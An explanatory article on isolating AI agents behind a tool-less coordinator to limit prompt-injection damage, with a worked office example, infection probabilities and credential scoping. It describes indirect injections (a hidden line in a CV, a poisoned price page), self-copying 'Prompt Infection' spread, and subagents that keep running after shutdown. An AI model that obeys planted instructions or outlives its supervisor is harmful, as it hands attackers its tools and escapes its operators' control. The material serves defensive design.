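# Isolating AI agents behind a coordinator: workers with narrow powers that cannot talk to each other

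## What the pattern is and what it is meant to prevent

Coordinator-and-worker isolation is a way of arranging several AI agents that share a job. One agent, the coordinator, takes the user's request, splits it into tasks and assigns each task to a worker. Each worker has narrow powers, reports only to the coordinator and cannot message the other workers. In the strict form of the design, the coordinator has no tools of its own and can only assign tasks and answer the user. The design is meant to limit the damage an attacker can do by taking control of an agent through text it reads. An attacker who takes over one worker should gain that worker's powers and little more. Many sources call the coordinator an orchestrator or supervisor, and the workers subagents, specialists or delegates.

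### Agents, tools and the context window

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. By predicting one token after another, it writes answers, plans or computer code, but on its own it produces only text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe how surrounding software, which they call scaffolding, turns such a model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes the next step, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the step after that.

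A tool is a function that the scaffolding runs when the model outputs a call to it, such as a function that queries a database or sends an email. If the scaffolding has no function for sending email, the model cannot send one, whatever text it produces. Because ordinary code enforces this limit, much of the design depends on which tools each agent has.

The context window is the text the model has to work from at each step. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned so far, joined into one sequence. Reid and colleagues warn that as the window fills, an agent may lose track of earlier instructions or drift from its assigned role.

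### Why instructions and data run together

Suppose a recruiter's AI assistant is told to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Prompt injection is text that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The CV is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system later reads.

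SQL injection, a flaw in web applications, looks similar. Text typed into a form field runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's text, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that language models allow no such fix. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV arrive as tokens in the same sequence, and the model uses all of them in the same way to predict what comes next. Developers can train a model to prioritise their instructions, put markers around outside text, or scan for attacks. These measures make attacks harder, but he doesn't expect any of them to remove the vulnerability. He is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly.

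David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but he thinks a language model is confusable by nature, so designers should plan for the worst case, in which a successful injection in effect gives the attacker direct use of every tool the agent holds. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a model that reads email from strangers should be able to do only what a stranger may do.

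David C says the problem is very likely permanent but does not claim to prove it. Still, a designer who relies on a future fix has no other defense when an attack gets through today.

### Four powers in one agent

A small firm that wants an assistant for office work could divide the four powers the assistant needs among four workers as follows.

| Worker | What it can do | Whose text it reads |
|---|---|---|
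| Web reader | Fetch public web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page |
| Inbox reader | Search and read the firm's mail | Anyone who writes to the firm |
| Records worker | Look up and change customer, supplier and invoice records | The firm's staff, and customers who fill in forms |
| Mail sender | Send a message from the firm's address | The coordinator |

Suppose the firm gives all four powers to a single agent. An employee asks it to compare a supplier's new quote with the supplier's published prices. The agent opens the price page, where an attacker has planted instructions. These enter the same context window as the employee's request, and if the agent follows them, the attacker can use every power the agent has. The agent could search the inbox for correspondence with the bank, pull the customer list and mail both to an outside address. It could change the supplier's account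 number in the records, so that the next payment goes to the attacker, or send customers a false invoice from the firm's real address. The attacker needs no stolen password or software bug, because each step is a tool call that the firm authorised the agent to make.

### The same request with four workers

The employee's request goes to the coordinator, which chooses a worker by reading a short description of each one. Strands Agents' *Multi-agent patterns*, a lesson for developers who build agents with the Strands toolkit, explains that the developer therefore writes no routing rules. In its version, the coordinator sends the worker a string of text, and the worker runs its own loop and returns a string. The worker's context resets between calls, so it keeps nothing from earlier tasks.

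For the quote, the coordinator might ask the inbox reader to find the supplier's latest offer and return the items and prices. It then asks the web reader for the published prices of those items, and the records worker for what the firm paid last year. Each worker starts with only its standing instructions and its task. The web reader does not have the firm's purchase history or customer list in context, and its task does not mention the inbox. The workers reply to the coordinator, which compares the figures. If the employee wanted an answer sent to the supplier, the coordinator gives the mail sender a recipient and a text. The coordinator then reports to the employee.

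The planted text still reaches the web reader, as it did the single agent, and may well take it over, since the pattern doesn't make a model harder to fool. But the web reader can only fetch pages and has no customer list to leak, so the attacker is mainly limited to manipulating its reply to the coordinator. The reply can contain a false price, or text that the coordinator follows as an instruction, which may give the attacker access to the mail sender. Because the attacker has to go through the coordinator to reach the other three workers, much of the design work concerns that route.

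The coordinator's lack of tools matters for the same reason. In one Strands example, the coordinator's only tool is a research specialist, which fits the strict form. Other products and examples are looser. *Create custom subagents*, in Anthropic's manual for the coding assistant Claude Code, includes a sample coordinator that can start two types of worker, read files and run shell commands. An attacker whose text reaches that coordinator can do harm without using another worker.

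### Star, chain and mesh

The layout described so far is a star, in which all messages pass through the centre. Reid and colleagues call it hub-and-spoke and give research pipelines and queries across several databases as typical uses.

In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. The firm's web reader would hand its findings to the records worker, which would hand its own result to the mail sender. Reid and colleagues show how an error can spread this way with the example of an invented manufacturer. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", and the purchasing agent, which takes the forecast as given, places rush orders for material to make 105,000. A falsehood planted by an attacker at the start of the chain would spread in the same way. A star lets the coordinator compare several replies side by side. However, Reid and colleagues point out that if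 the coordinator splits the job badly, every worker is affected, because workers generally do not see the whole task.

In a mesh, every agent can message every other. With a coordinator and *n* workers, a star has *n* links, while a mesh has *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The firm's four workers need four links in a star and ten in a mesh, and the six extra links all connect workers directly to each other. One of them connects the web reader, which reads text written by strangers, to the mail sender. Passing information along such a link is called lateral communication, and the pattern exists largely to prevent it.

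Claude Code offers both isolated workers and meshes. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends teams of agents that message each other for work such as debugging, where several agents test rival explanations and challenge one another's findings. Isolated workers cannot challenge each other this way because they report only to the coordinator.

The same manual shows how easily a star acquires extra links. An ordinary Claude Code subagent returns its result to the agent that called it, but subagents that Claude named when it started them can also message each other. The team feature is off by default. Once a user turns it on, a subagent that Claude names normally starts as a teammate, so a team can form without anyone asking for one. Teammates that run inside the main terminal keep the messaging tool even when the developer's definition of that worker forbids it. A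 reviewer who reads "subagents" in a design document therefore cannot assume a star, and has to check which messages the agents can send.

### Two meanings of isolation

Product documentation often describes workers as isolated. This can mean that a worker has a separate context, so it does not see the text that the other agents see. It can also mean that a worker has a separate execution environment, so it cannot access the others' files, network connections or credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems). Many products provide only the separate context.

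Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* defines a subagent as "an isolated Claude instance with its own context window". Strands uses "agent isolation" to mean a separate context window, model and set of tools. The benefit Strands puts first is that a specialist can work through thousands of tokens of logs or web pages and return a short conclusion, which keeps the coordinator's context clean. That is a good reason to split up a job, but it concerns the quality of the work, and a product can provide this benefit in full while its workers share one computer and one login.

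According to Claude Code's subagent manual, each subagent has its own context window but inherits the main conversation's tools and permissions unless the developer restricts it. Subagents also start in the same working directory, so two workers that never see each other's text can still edit the same file. If the main conversation skips permission prompts, its subagents do too, and a subagent's own definition cannot override this. A developer can give each subagent a short list of permitted tools. Another setting gives a subagent its own copy of the code repository, which keeps its edits apart from the main copy but does not in itself separate network access or credentials.

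Each worker needs both a separate context, which limits what it knows if compromised, and a separate environment, which limits what it can access. Suppose the small firm's four workers have separate contexts but run on one machine under one user account, and the web reader can run shell commands to convert the documents it downloads. An attacker who takes over the web reader could look for the password to the records database, or leave a file where the records worker will read it. Shared files and networks of this kind undo the separation even if the agents never exchange messages. The separation could also fail if the firm put each worker on its own machine but had the coordinator paste every reply in full into the next worker's task, because the attacker's text would travel with it.

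### Least privilege and the OpenSSH precedent

Security engineers worked on the underlying problem long before language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic account of least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should hold only the privileges the job requires. Its glossary also defines "complete isolation", in which no information or control can flow between compartments. The firm's workers are deliberately less isolated than that, because they must receive tasks and send replies. A closer match is what the paper calls confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. The firm wants its inbox reader to be confined in this way.

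The closest precedent for this layout is a change to OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. Its server needed superuser rights (full control of the machine) throughout a session, so a bug in almost any part of it could give an attacker those rights. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server into two processes. An unprivileged child handles all communication with the network. Until the user logs in, the child has no special rights and can reach only an empty directory in the file system. A privileged parent, the monitor, checks each request from the child against a table of the requests allowed at that stage, some of which are valid only once. If the child needs a digital signature, the monitor produces it without revealing the key. If the child sends an invalid request, the monitor shuts down. One child cannot send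 signals to another.

The split moved about two thirds of the code, counting outside libraries, into the unprivileged part. Provos and colleagues then examined five known bugs in OpenSSH and its libraries, each of which could have given an attacker superuser rights. They concluded that the split would have contained all five, including some that nobody knew of when they built it. They analyzed past bugs and did not test the split against live attackers. The split slowed an uncompressed login only slightly, from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds.

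The OpenSSH monitor differs from a coordinator that is itself a language model. The monitor is about 900 lines of ordinary code. Each request carries a number for its type, and the monitor either finds that number in its table or stops. A programmer can read all the code and establish what the monitor will accept. A language model coordinator reads free text, and it has the same weakness that let an attacker take over the web reader.

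Another difference is that the monitor holds the powers in OpenSSH, while the workers hold them in the firm's assistant. An attacker who takes over OpenSSH's child process before login therefore gets almost nothing, although Provos and colleagues admit that the child could still open local network connections or exhaust the machine's resources. An attacker who takes over the assistant's records worker can change records, however well the firm has separated that worker from the rest.

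## Estimating how far one compromised agent can reach

A compromised agent's reach, which practitioners often call the blast radius, is everything it can read, change or cause other agents to do. If an attacker controls the firm's records worker, they may also be able to read the firm's mail or send messages, depending on which agents read that worker's replies and what those agents do with them. A designer can estimate this reach before anyone builds the system.

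### Tracing the arrows

The designer first lists every agent, including the coordinator, and its powers, then draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first agent's output enters the second agent's context. Finally, the designer picks an agent that an attacker could take over, follows the arrows from it as far as they lead, and lists the powers of every agent along the way, including the first.

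*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of graph to study how false claims spread among agents. It bases the arrows on logs of which messages entered which agent's context. Once a system is running, logs are more reliable than the design document, because a star layout can acquire links that nobody planned, as happens with Claude Code's named subagents.

In the firm's star, an arrow leads from the web reader to the coordinator, which reads its replies. Arrows lead from the coordinator to the inbox reader, the records worker and the mail sender, which read the tasks it writes. Counted this way, the web reader can reach every power in the system. The result would be the same for a single agent with all four powers, or for the web reader in a mesh.

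Four workers in a mesh have 12 one-way channels between them, because each can write to three others. In a star, they have no direct channels to each other, but an attacker's instruction can still travel between any two workers through the coordinator. This takes two steps instead of one, and the coordinator has to pass the instruction on.

The list is therefore a worst case, because it assumes that every agent obeys what it reads. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), a threat model for multi-agent systems, attributes the spread of injections to messages between agents, shared trust, and a lack of checks at the boundaries. Of these, the arrows record only the messages. The designer can shorten the list only by removing a power or an arrow. Without its arrow to the coordinator, the web reader could only fetch pages, but the firm would never learn the supplier's prices.

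An attack that works elsewhere can fail if no path carries the planted text back to an agent. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) attacked local copies of an AI research assistant and a trading system in 20 scenarios. The attacks failed in three, and in two of those the planted text ended up in a saved file that no agent automatically read again.

### A worked example with invented numbers

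To compare the layouts, the designer also needs to know how likely each agent is to pass on an attack. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an attacker has taken over the web reader, which now puts the attacker's instruction into everything it writes. Any other worker that receives the instruction obeys it with probability 0.3. In the star, the coordinator relays the instruction with probability 0.2, always to all three other workers at once.

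In the mesh, the web reader writes to the three workers directly. Each worker has a 0.7 chance of ignoring the instruction, so the chance that all three ignore it is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.343 = 0.657, or about 66%. In the star, the coordinator has to relay the instruction first, which has a 0.2 chance of happening, so the chance that at least one worker obeys falls to 0.2 × 0.657 = 0.131, or about 13%. Both figures leave out what a newly compromised worker might do next.

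Xie and colleagues apply the same reasoning from the receiver's side. Let β be the chance that a false claim passes along one arrow, and *s*ⱼ the chance that sender *j* holds the claim. The chance that an agent that doesn't yet hold the claim adopts it in a given round is 1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ), where the product runs over every sender *j* that writes to that agent.

An attacker who can plant text on a web page once can usually do so again. The table gives the chance of at least one success after several attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. In the star, each attempt has a 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 chance of taking over the mail sender.

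| Attempts | Mesh: any other worker | Star: any other worker | Star: the mail sender | Star with no tool for sending mail: mail sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 13% | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 51% | 27% | 0% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 95% | 0% |

An attacker cannot get an agent to use a tool it doesn't have. If no agent has a tool that can send mail, rewording the attack won't get mail sent, no matter how many times the attacker tries. A bug in the surrounding code could still make it possible. A model's tendency to refuse, filters, and warnings in an agent's instructions only lower the odds that each attempt succeeds. They help a lot against an attacker who gets one try, but much less against one who can keep trying.

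Liang and colleagues built a prototype defense that scores how far to trust each agent and restricts those with low scores. In a star network, it cut the measured attack success rate from 55% to 4.1%. At that rate, an attacker with fifty independent attempts would still have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate the attacker's chances if they keep sending the same text, since a coordinator that refuses one wording may refuse it every time. But attackers can revise their text. Liang and colleagues allowed themselves up to ten rounds of revision in each of their 20 scenarios. They succeeded in 17 and needed four rounds on average.

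Tests of a single agent may give a designer misleading numbers for the arrows. *When Child Inherits* (2026), a paper on how attacks pass between agents and the subagents they start, describes earlier evidence that models may obey a malicious request from a peer agent even when they resist the identical request as a direct injection. A worker that resists an attack when tested alone could therefore obey the same text when it comes from the coordinator.

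### When every agent runs the same model

The worked example also assumes that the three workers decide independently. If they all run the same model, they have the same training and probably many of the same weaknesses, so a text that fools one is more likely to fool the others.

In the extreme case, the three workers always obey or refuse together. The chance that the attacker in the mesh gains at least one worker then falls from 66% to 30%, because the workers in effect make a single decision. But the chance of gaining all three rises from 2.7% (0.3³) to 30%. The rise matters more for an attack that needs several workers, such as one to find the customer list and another to mail it out. The firm's real workers would fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, because they have different instructions and tasks even if they share a model.

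The evidence that agents running on the same model fail together is indirect. Liang and colleagues tested three models and found that the choice of model affected the attack's success rate more than the layout or the software framework did. The first agent to read the planted text passed it on in 74% to 94% of runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 56% to 76% with GPT-4o. If a firm runs every agent on a susceptible model, every connection between its agents is likely to be vulnerable. Giving the coordinator a different model from the workers should help, since the same text would then have to work on both, but these experiments did not test that.

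### Prompt Infection

Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed early on, in *Prompt Infection*, that an injection can spread from agent to agent. Their planted text instructs an agent to drop its task, do something for the attacker that suits its role, and repeat the whole text in its output. The next agent reads that output and does the same. The text can also include a note to which each agent adds what it finds. This lets a database agent that cannot send anything outside the system pass its data to an agent that can.

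Lee and Tiwari built applications in which the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents such as a summarizer, an editor and a writer refined its output. They wrote 120 user requests and tested each one with planted texts for scams, malware and manipulated content, making 360 pairs. Data theft required at least three agents to fail: one that read the document, one that read a file of personal data, and one that wrote code to send the data out. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are both old models now.

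They compared giving every agent the full message history with giving agents only part of what their predecessors had written. In a chain of five agents, a full history means ten arrows, because each agent's output enters the context of every later agent. If each agent sees only the previous agent's output, there are four. The self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often with partial histories, where a single agent could stop it by ignoring the text. A version that didn't copy itself had trouble getting past the second agent.

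With full histories, copying mattered less for GPT-4o. For scams, malware and manipulated content, the self-copying text had a success rate 13.92% higher than the simpler one, while with GPT-3.5 Turbo it was 209% more effective. For data theft, copying helped when there were three agents, but in longer chains the simpler text did 8.48% better on average. Lee and Tiwari suggest that having to reproduce the text made an already complicated job harder for the agents.

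Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o, the stronger model, than against GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Lee and Tiwari sorted the failed self-copying attacks by cause, they found that GPT-4o had ignored the planted text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in only 9%. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often tried to comply and made a mistake, such as copying the text incompletely. GPT-4o made fewer such mistakes once it had started to follow the attacker.

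In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents, where agents met in random pairs and talked. The researchers overwrote one agent's instructions and let the infection spread through conversation. It reached all ten agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns and all fifty in the largest after about 11. The number of infected agents grew quickly at first, then more slowly as fewer uninfected agents remained.

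This spread depended on the agents' memory. Each agent retrieved its three highest-ranked memories, and a language model rated each memory's importance. The infectious text caused that model to give it the top rating. Without this trick, the infection died out after three turns.

In tests of defenses, marking text from other agents with a special symbol stopped every attack at first. Lee and Tiwari then reworked their attack text to get around the symbol, and 76% of attacks succeeded. Labelling each message with its sender's name reduced the success rate by only 5%. Combining the two measures stopped every attack, but Lee and Tiwari tested only handwritten attacks and warn that attacks generated by an algorithm could get past these defenses.

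Neither experiment used a coordinator without tools, so the rates do not measure the firm's layout. But they show why the designer has to keep following the arrows after the first agent they reach.

### Does the layout change how far an attack spreads?

In another early study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) planted mistakes instead of instructions. They made one agent at a time unreliable in six existing systems, either by rewriting the agent's role so that it produced subtle errors or by inserting errors directly into its messages. The systems worked on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in flat systems where agents talk as equals, and 5.5% in hierarchies with an agent at the top.

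This result is only partial support for the star, because the lower agents in the hierarchies could also talk to each other. Huang and colleagues credit the result to the top agent, which saw several answers to the same question and could spot a bad one. The firm's coordinator usually gets one answer to each question, so if the web reader invents a price, the coordinator has no second reading of the page to compare it with. The six systems also had different roles and between two and five agents, so the differences in their results may not be due to layout alone.

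Another 2024 study, NetSafe by Yu and colleagues, looked at how agents accept and amplify a falsehood from another agent. According to *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), it combined measures of the graph with measures of how a system behaves under attack, such as the drop in task performance.

Later studies have compared layouts more directly. Liang and colleagues planted instructions in web pages and files, trying to reach an agent that could run commands and change files but took messages only from other agents. Xie and colleagues planted a single false claim and counted how many agents came to rely on it. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, had five agents judge the same cases, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They replaced some agents' answers with a verdict based only on the person's gender and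 counted how many later decisions changed.

| Study | What the figures count | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Runs in which the target took a harmful action, averaged over three models and three frameworks | 61% | 49% | 48% |
| Xie and colleagues | Agents holding the false claim at the end | 100% | 92% | 98% |
| Chataigner and colleagues, with the model Qwen3-8B | Later decisions that changed | About 27% of outer agents' decisions after a change at the centre; almost none at the centre after changes to one to three outer agents | About 25% of the second agent's decisions after a change to the first | About 10% after changes to four of the five agents |

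The studies largely agree that an attacker is most dangerous at the centre. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) derives this from a model of how people form opinions. Agents repeatedly revise their views after hearing from others, while one attacker never changes its view. The attacker's influence is the share of the group's final average opinion that comes from the attacker's starting opinion. For an attacker at the centre of a star with *N* agents, that share is 1/*N* + ψ(*N* − 1)/*N*, where ψ is the weight an ordinary agent gives to others' views instead of its own.

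With five agents, an invented ψ of 0.5 and equal attention to every peer, the attacker's share is 60% at the centre of a star, 36% in a full mesh and 28% at the edge of a star. The order is the same for any group of three or more agents. However, this model covers persuasion over repeated rounds and assumes that the attacker cannot inject instructions. The firm's workers don't debate, and a single injected instruction could do harm if a worker obeys it.

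False claims also spread more easily through hubs in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). The paper estimates the reproduction number, a measure from epidemiology, which here is how many further agents each affected agent passes a false claim to. An outbreak tends to die out if this number is below 1. Without a defense, it was 0.86 in a ring, where each agent talks only to its neighbors, and 1.21 in a network where a few agents have most of the links.

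The results disagree about chains and meshes. Chataigner and colleagues found that a biased answer had a strong effect in the chain because each agent saw only the case and its predecessor's answer. In the mesh, agents saw several other opinions and could outvote a biased one. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025), a taxonomy of risks between language models, describes the same trade-off, in which sparse links limit the spread of an error but make it harder for the group to correct.

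Hearing from more agents helps less when several repeat the same falsehood. In *Colosseum* (2026), attackers spread a false claim about one agent, for example that it was away all week. In most layouts, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of attackers. The firm's coordinator could face a similar problem if two workers read the same poisoned document and both report its contents as fact.

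To reach an agent with the right tool, an instruction has to stay intact through each relay. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer routes in a chain and repeated exchanges in a mesh gave agents more chances to reword or reject the instruction, while a hub passed it on with less loss. These results are closer to the firm's case than the studies of opinions are, because the attacker wanted an action from an agent that outsiders could not contact. But their star may not have been a strict one, since they describe several possible routes to the target, and a strict star has only one direct route between any two workers, through the hub.

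Their success rates also come from an attacker who had worked out the layout and planned a route. Without such a plan, GPT-4o systems took the harmful action in 6% to 8% of runs in the star and 2% to 4% in the chain and mesh. With planning, the rate in the star was 48% to 54%. The layout therefore gives some protection against an attacker without a plan, but much less against one who has studied the system.

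Two older attacks had succeeded against single agents in 37% to 77% of attempts, but they never got the multi-agent systems to take a harmful action such as deleting a file. The comparison favors the multi-agent systems, because an attack on a single agent counted as a success if it only caused a click on a malicious pop-up or a wrong answer.

In Xie and colleagues' model of repeated rounds, a false claim planted in one agent tends to grow at first if βρ is greater than δ. β is again the chance that the claim passes along an arrow, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it in a given round. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the arrows feed back into each other. With two-way arrows between the coordinator and four workers, ρ is 2 in a star and 4 in a full mesh. The star therefore has half the tendency to amplify a claim for the same β and δ.

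In the experiments, however, agents almost never dropped the claim (δ was 0 in the star and 0.025 in the mesh), so it could spread to nearly every agent in either layout. Workers whose context resets after each task should forget it much more often. But the coordinator keeps its context while it handles the request, so a false claim can remain there and enter later tasks.

The worked example used one chance of obedience for both layouts, but Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.67 per arrow in the star and 0.37 in the mesh. If these values applied to the firm, the chance of affecting at least one other worker would be about 65% in the star instead of 13%, and about 75% in the mesh instead of 66%. The estimates concern false claims and may not hold for instructions.

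Researchers have not settled on a ranking of layouts that the firm could use. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), in which the harmful request comes from the user, also finds that the effect of layout varies with the task. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), describes research on risks between interacting agents as "largely exploratory". The firm's star did well in the worked example because its coordinator relayed only one instruction in five. If it relayed nine in ten, the chance of losing another worker would rise from 13% to 59%, close to the mesh's 66%.

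## Dividing tools, data and credentials among the workers

Even if a coordinator repeatedly relays an attacker's instruction, the attacker gains only the powers of the agents that obey it, so the designer has to decide which powers to keep apart. The basic rule is that an agent that reads text from strangers should not also hold private data or be able to act outside the system. An attacker who takes over an agent restricted in this way finds little to steal and has no direct way to do damage with it.

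### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, all together. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content telling the agent to find the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

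The ways data can leave a system are easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that makes a web request can carry stolen data out, even if it only loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. Counting an agent's tools is also not enough, because a single tool can combine all three capabilities. His example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes that exposed that code.

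Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- (A) it processes untrustworthy inputs
- (B) it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- (C) it can change state or communicate externally

A new session starts with a fresh context window. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of state changes because his trifecta covers only data theft, not attacks such as changing a supplier's account number.

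Having only two properties doesn't make an agent safe. Willison later objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads web pages and sends mail could send false invoices without seeing customer records. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege and says the rule does not cover lesser harms, such as misinformation in an agent's answer.

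### Checking the firm's four workers

| Worker | A: untrusted input | B: private data | C: change or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Yes | Only what its task contains | Yes, through the addresses it requests |
| Inbox reader | Yes | Yes | No, if it cannot open links or load images |
| Records worker | Yes, from customers' forms | Yes | Yes, it can change records |
| Mail sender | Whatever the coordinator passes on | Whatever the coordinator passes on | Yes |

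The records worker fails the Rule of Two. A customer could type an instruction into a form, and the worker could change an invoice after reading it. For the quote comparison, the firm can solve this by giving the worker a tool that only looks up records. For requests that need a change, the firm could use a separate worker that never reads what customers typed, or have an employee approve each change.

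The inbox reader passes, but it breaks the basic rule because strangers' messages and private correspondence arrive in the same inbox. Meta's example of an email assistant suggests letting it read only mail from trusted senders, or letting it read everything but send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The firm has already removed its inbox reader's ability to send. It could also limit each task to messages from the supplier in question, so that a compromised reader would have access to less mail.

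Two of Meta's examples apply to the firm's web reader. A research assistant uses a browser with no saved logins and receives limited private information. A travel assistant may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it composed itself. This restriction on addresses would prevent the firm's web reader from hiding data in them.

### How separate powers recombine

Every worker could pass Meta's Rule of Two and the system could still fail, because the rule applies to one session and each worker starts a new one. In the firm's system, the web reader handles untrusted input (A), the inbox reader has access to private data (B), the mail sender can communicate externally (C), and the coordinator connects all three.

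Meta says the aim is to stop an attack from getting from A to B to C. Starting a fresh session stops it only if neither the attacker's instruction nor the stolen data carries over. The coordinator has no tools, but it reads text derived from web pages (A), receives private data in workers' replies (B), and can tell a worker to send mail (C). Judged by what it can cause, it has all three properties in a single session.

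OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends reviewing capabilities in combination as well as individually. Access to sensitive data and a tool for sending messages may each be acceptable alone, but together they make it possible to disclose the data. In the firm's star layout, the reviewer has to look for such pairs across all the workers the coordinator can instruct.

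Access controls on individual workers can't stop the coordinator from passing them restricted data. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, proposes that the data's owner set a ceiling on what any subagent may obtain. It concedes that a parent agent can look up a record and paste it into the subagent's prompt. The ceiling therefore provides least privilege and an audit record, but not confinement. Likewise, the firm can deny the mail sender access to the customer list, but the coordinator can still include the list in a message for it to send.

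### What to scope

The designer should grant each worker specific actions rather than access to a whole service, since a single service often offers actions with very different risks. OpenAI's guide separates searching a service, changing its records, sending something out and administering the service. It also warns that an update can add a write action to a connector that was read-only, so new actions should stay blocked until someone has reviewed them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a browser agent whose permission to read one page should not also let it submit forms.

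The data a worker can access also needs limits. For the quote, the records worker needs only last year's purchases from one supplier. If its login opens the whole database, an instruction to look only at that supplier will not stop an attacker who controls the worker, so the database or the credential has to enforce the limit.

In *CAPMAS* (2026), Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher describe credentials that an agent can narrow before passing them on. With a standard access token, the issuer signs a fixed list of permissions, so an agent that passes on the token passes on everything. To get a narrower one, the agent has to contact a central server. CAPMAS instead uses macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add a restriction. In the firm's case, the signatures could be:

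s₀ = HMAC(secret, "request 123")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "supplier 42 only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

HMAC combines a key and a text into a short code, and it is infeasible to work back from the code to the key. The records worker receives the three texts and s₂. It could add another restriction, but to remove "read only" it would need s₁, which it cannot calculate from s₂. Only the issuer knows the secret, and it checks the token by repeating the calculation.

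CAPMAS also chooses the initial permissions before any agent runs, using a small model to match the user's request against descriptions of what is available. In Veski and colleagues' own tests, for about 90% of requests it found every permission needed; in the rest, an agent might lack something it needs. It also removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have had with the user's full access. Narrowing a token was about 30 times faster than getting a new one from the central server.

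This method doesn't fit a tool-free coordinator well, because the coordinator would have to hold a token covering the whole job before it could narrow one for each worker. *Subjects, Not Authors* avoids this by having the parent pass on proof of the subagent's identity and origin instead of a token that carries rights. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a custodian that holds the credentials, checks the agent's grant and carries out the operation itself. OpenSSH's monitor similarly signs for the child process without revealing the key. A compromised worker could still misuse its grant, but it would have no password to leak.

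Fixed roles can also be too broad, because a coordinator decides the tasks as it goes. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore recommends that the orchestrator check the permissions requested for each subagent against its task, and that the surrounding software enforce the result. If the orchestrator is a language model, an attacker may be able to influence that check, so the firm would do better to do the check in ordinary code.

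Credentials should not outlast the task. OpenAI's guide recommends short-lived credentials for one task and one resource, kept out of the agent's context window. It treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate steps, since a token may remain valid after its task ends, and revoking a token does not stop work in progress. For high-stakes fields such as healthcare, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends granting access only when the task begins.

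The worker itself should also stop when the task ends. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where someone shuts down a supervisor but its subagents keep running unnoticed. It recommends passing the stop signal to the subagents and rechecking authorization at every privileged action, especially after a delay or retry.

Finally, a worker that can start other workers adds agents that the designer did not count when estimating reach. None of the firm's four workers needs this power. For systems that need it, *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests separate rules on which permissions an agent may pass on, and having an outside verifier approve the transfer.

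Most of these recommendations rest on engineering judgment. *Authorization Architectures* finds that proposals agree on narrowing authority at each handover, but calls this an intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a settled consensus.

### Red Hat's workers for metrics, logs and runbooks

*Build a multi-agent supervisor pattern on Red Hat AI* (Red Hat, 2026) applies this kind of scoping to a checkout failure at an online shop. An investigator needs performance metrics, application logs, and runbooks (written procedures and reports on past incidents). A single agent would need access to all three systems, and a customer's request could leave malicious text in the logs it reads.

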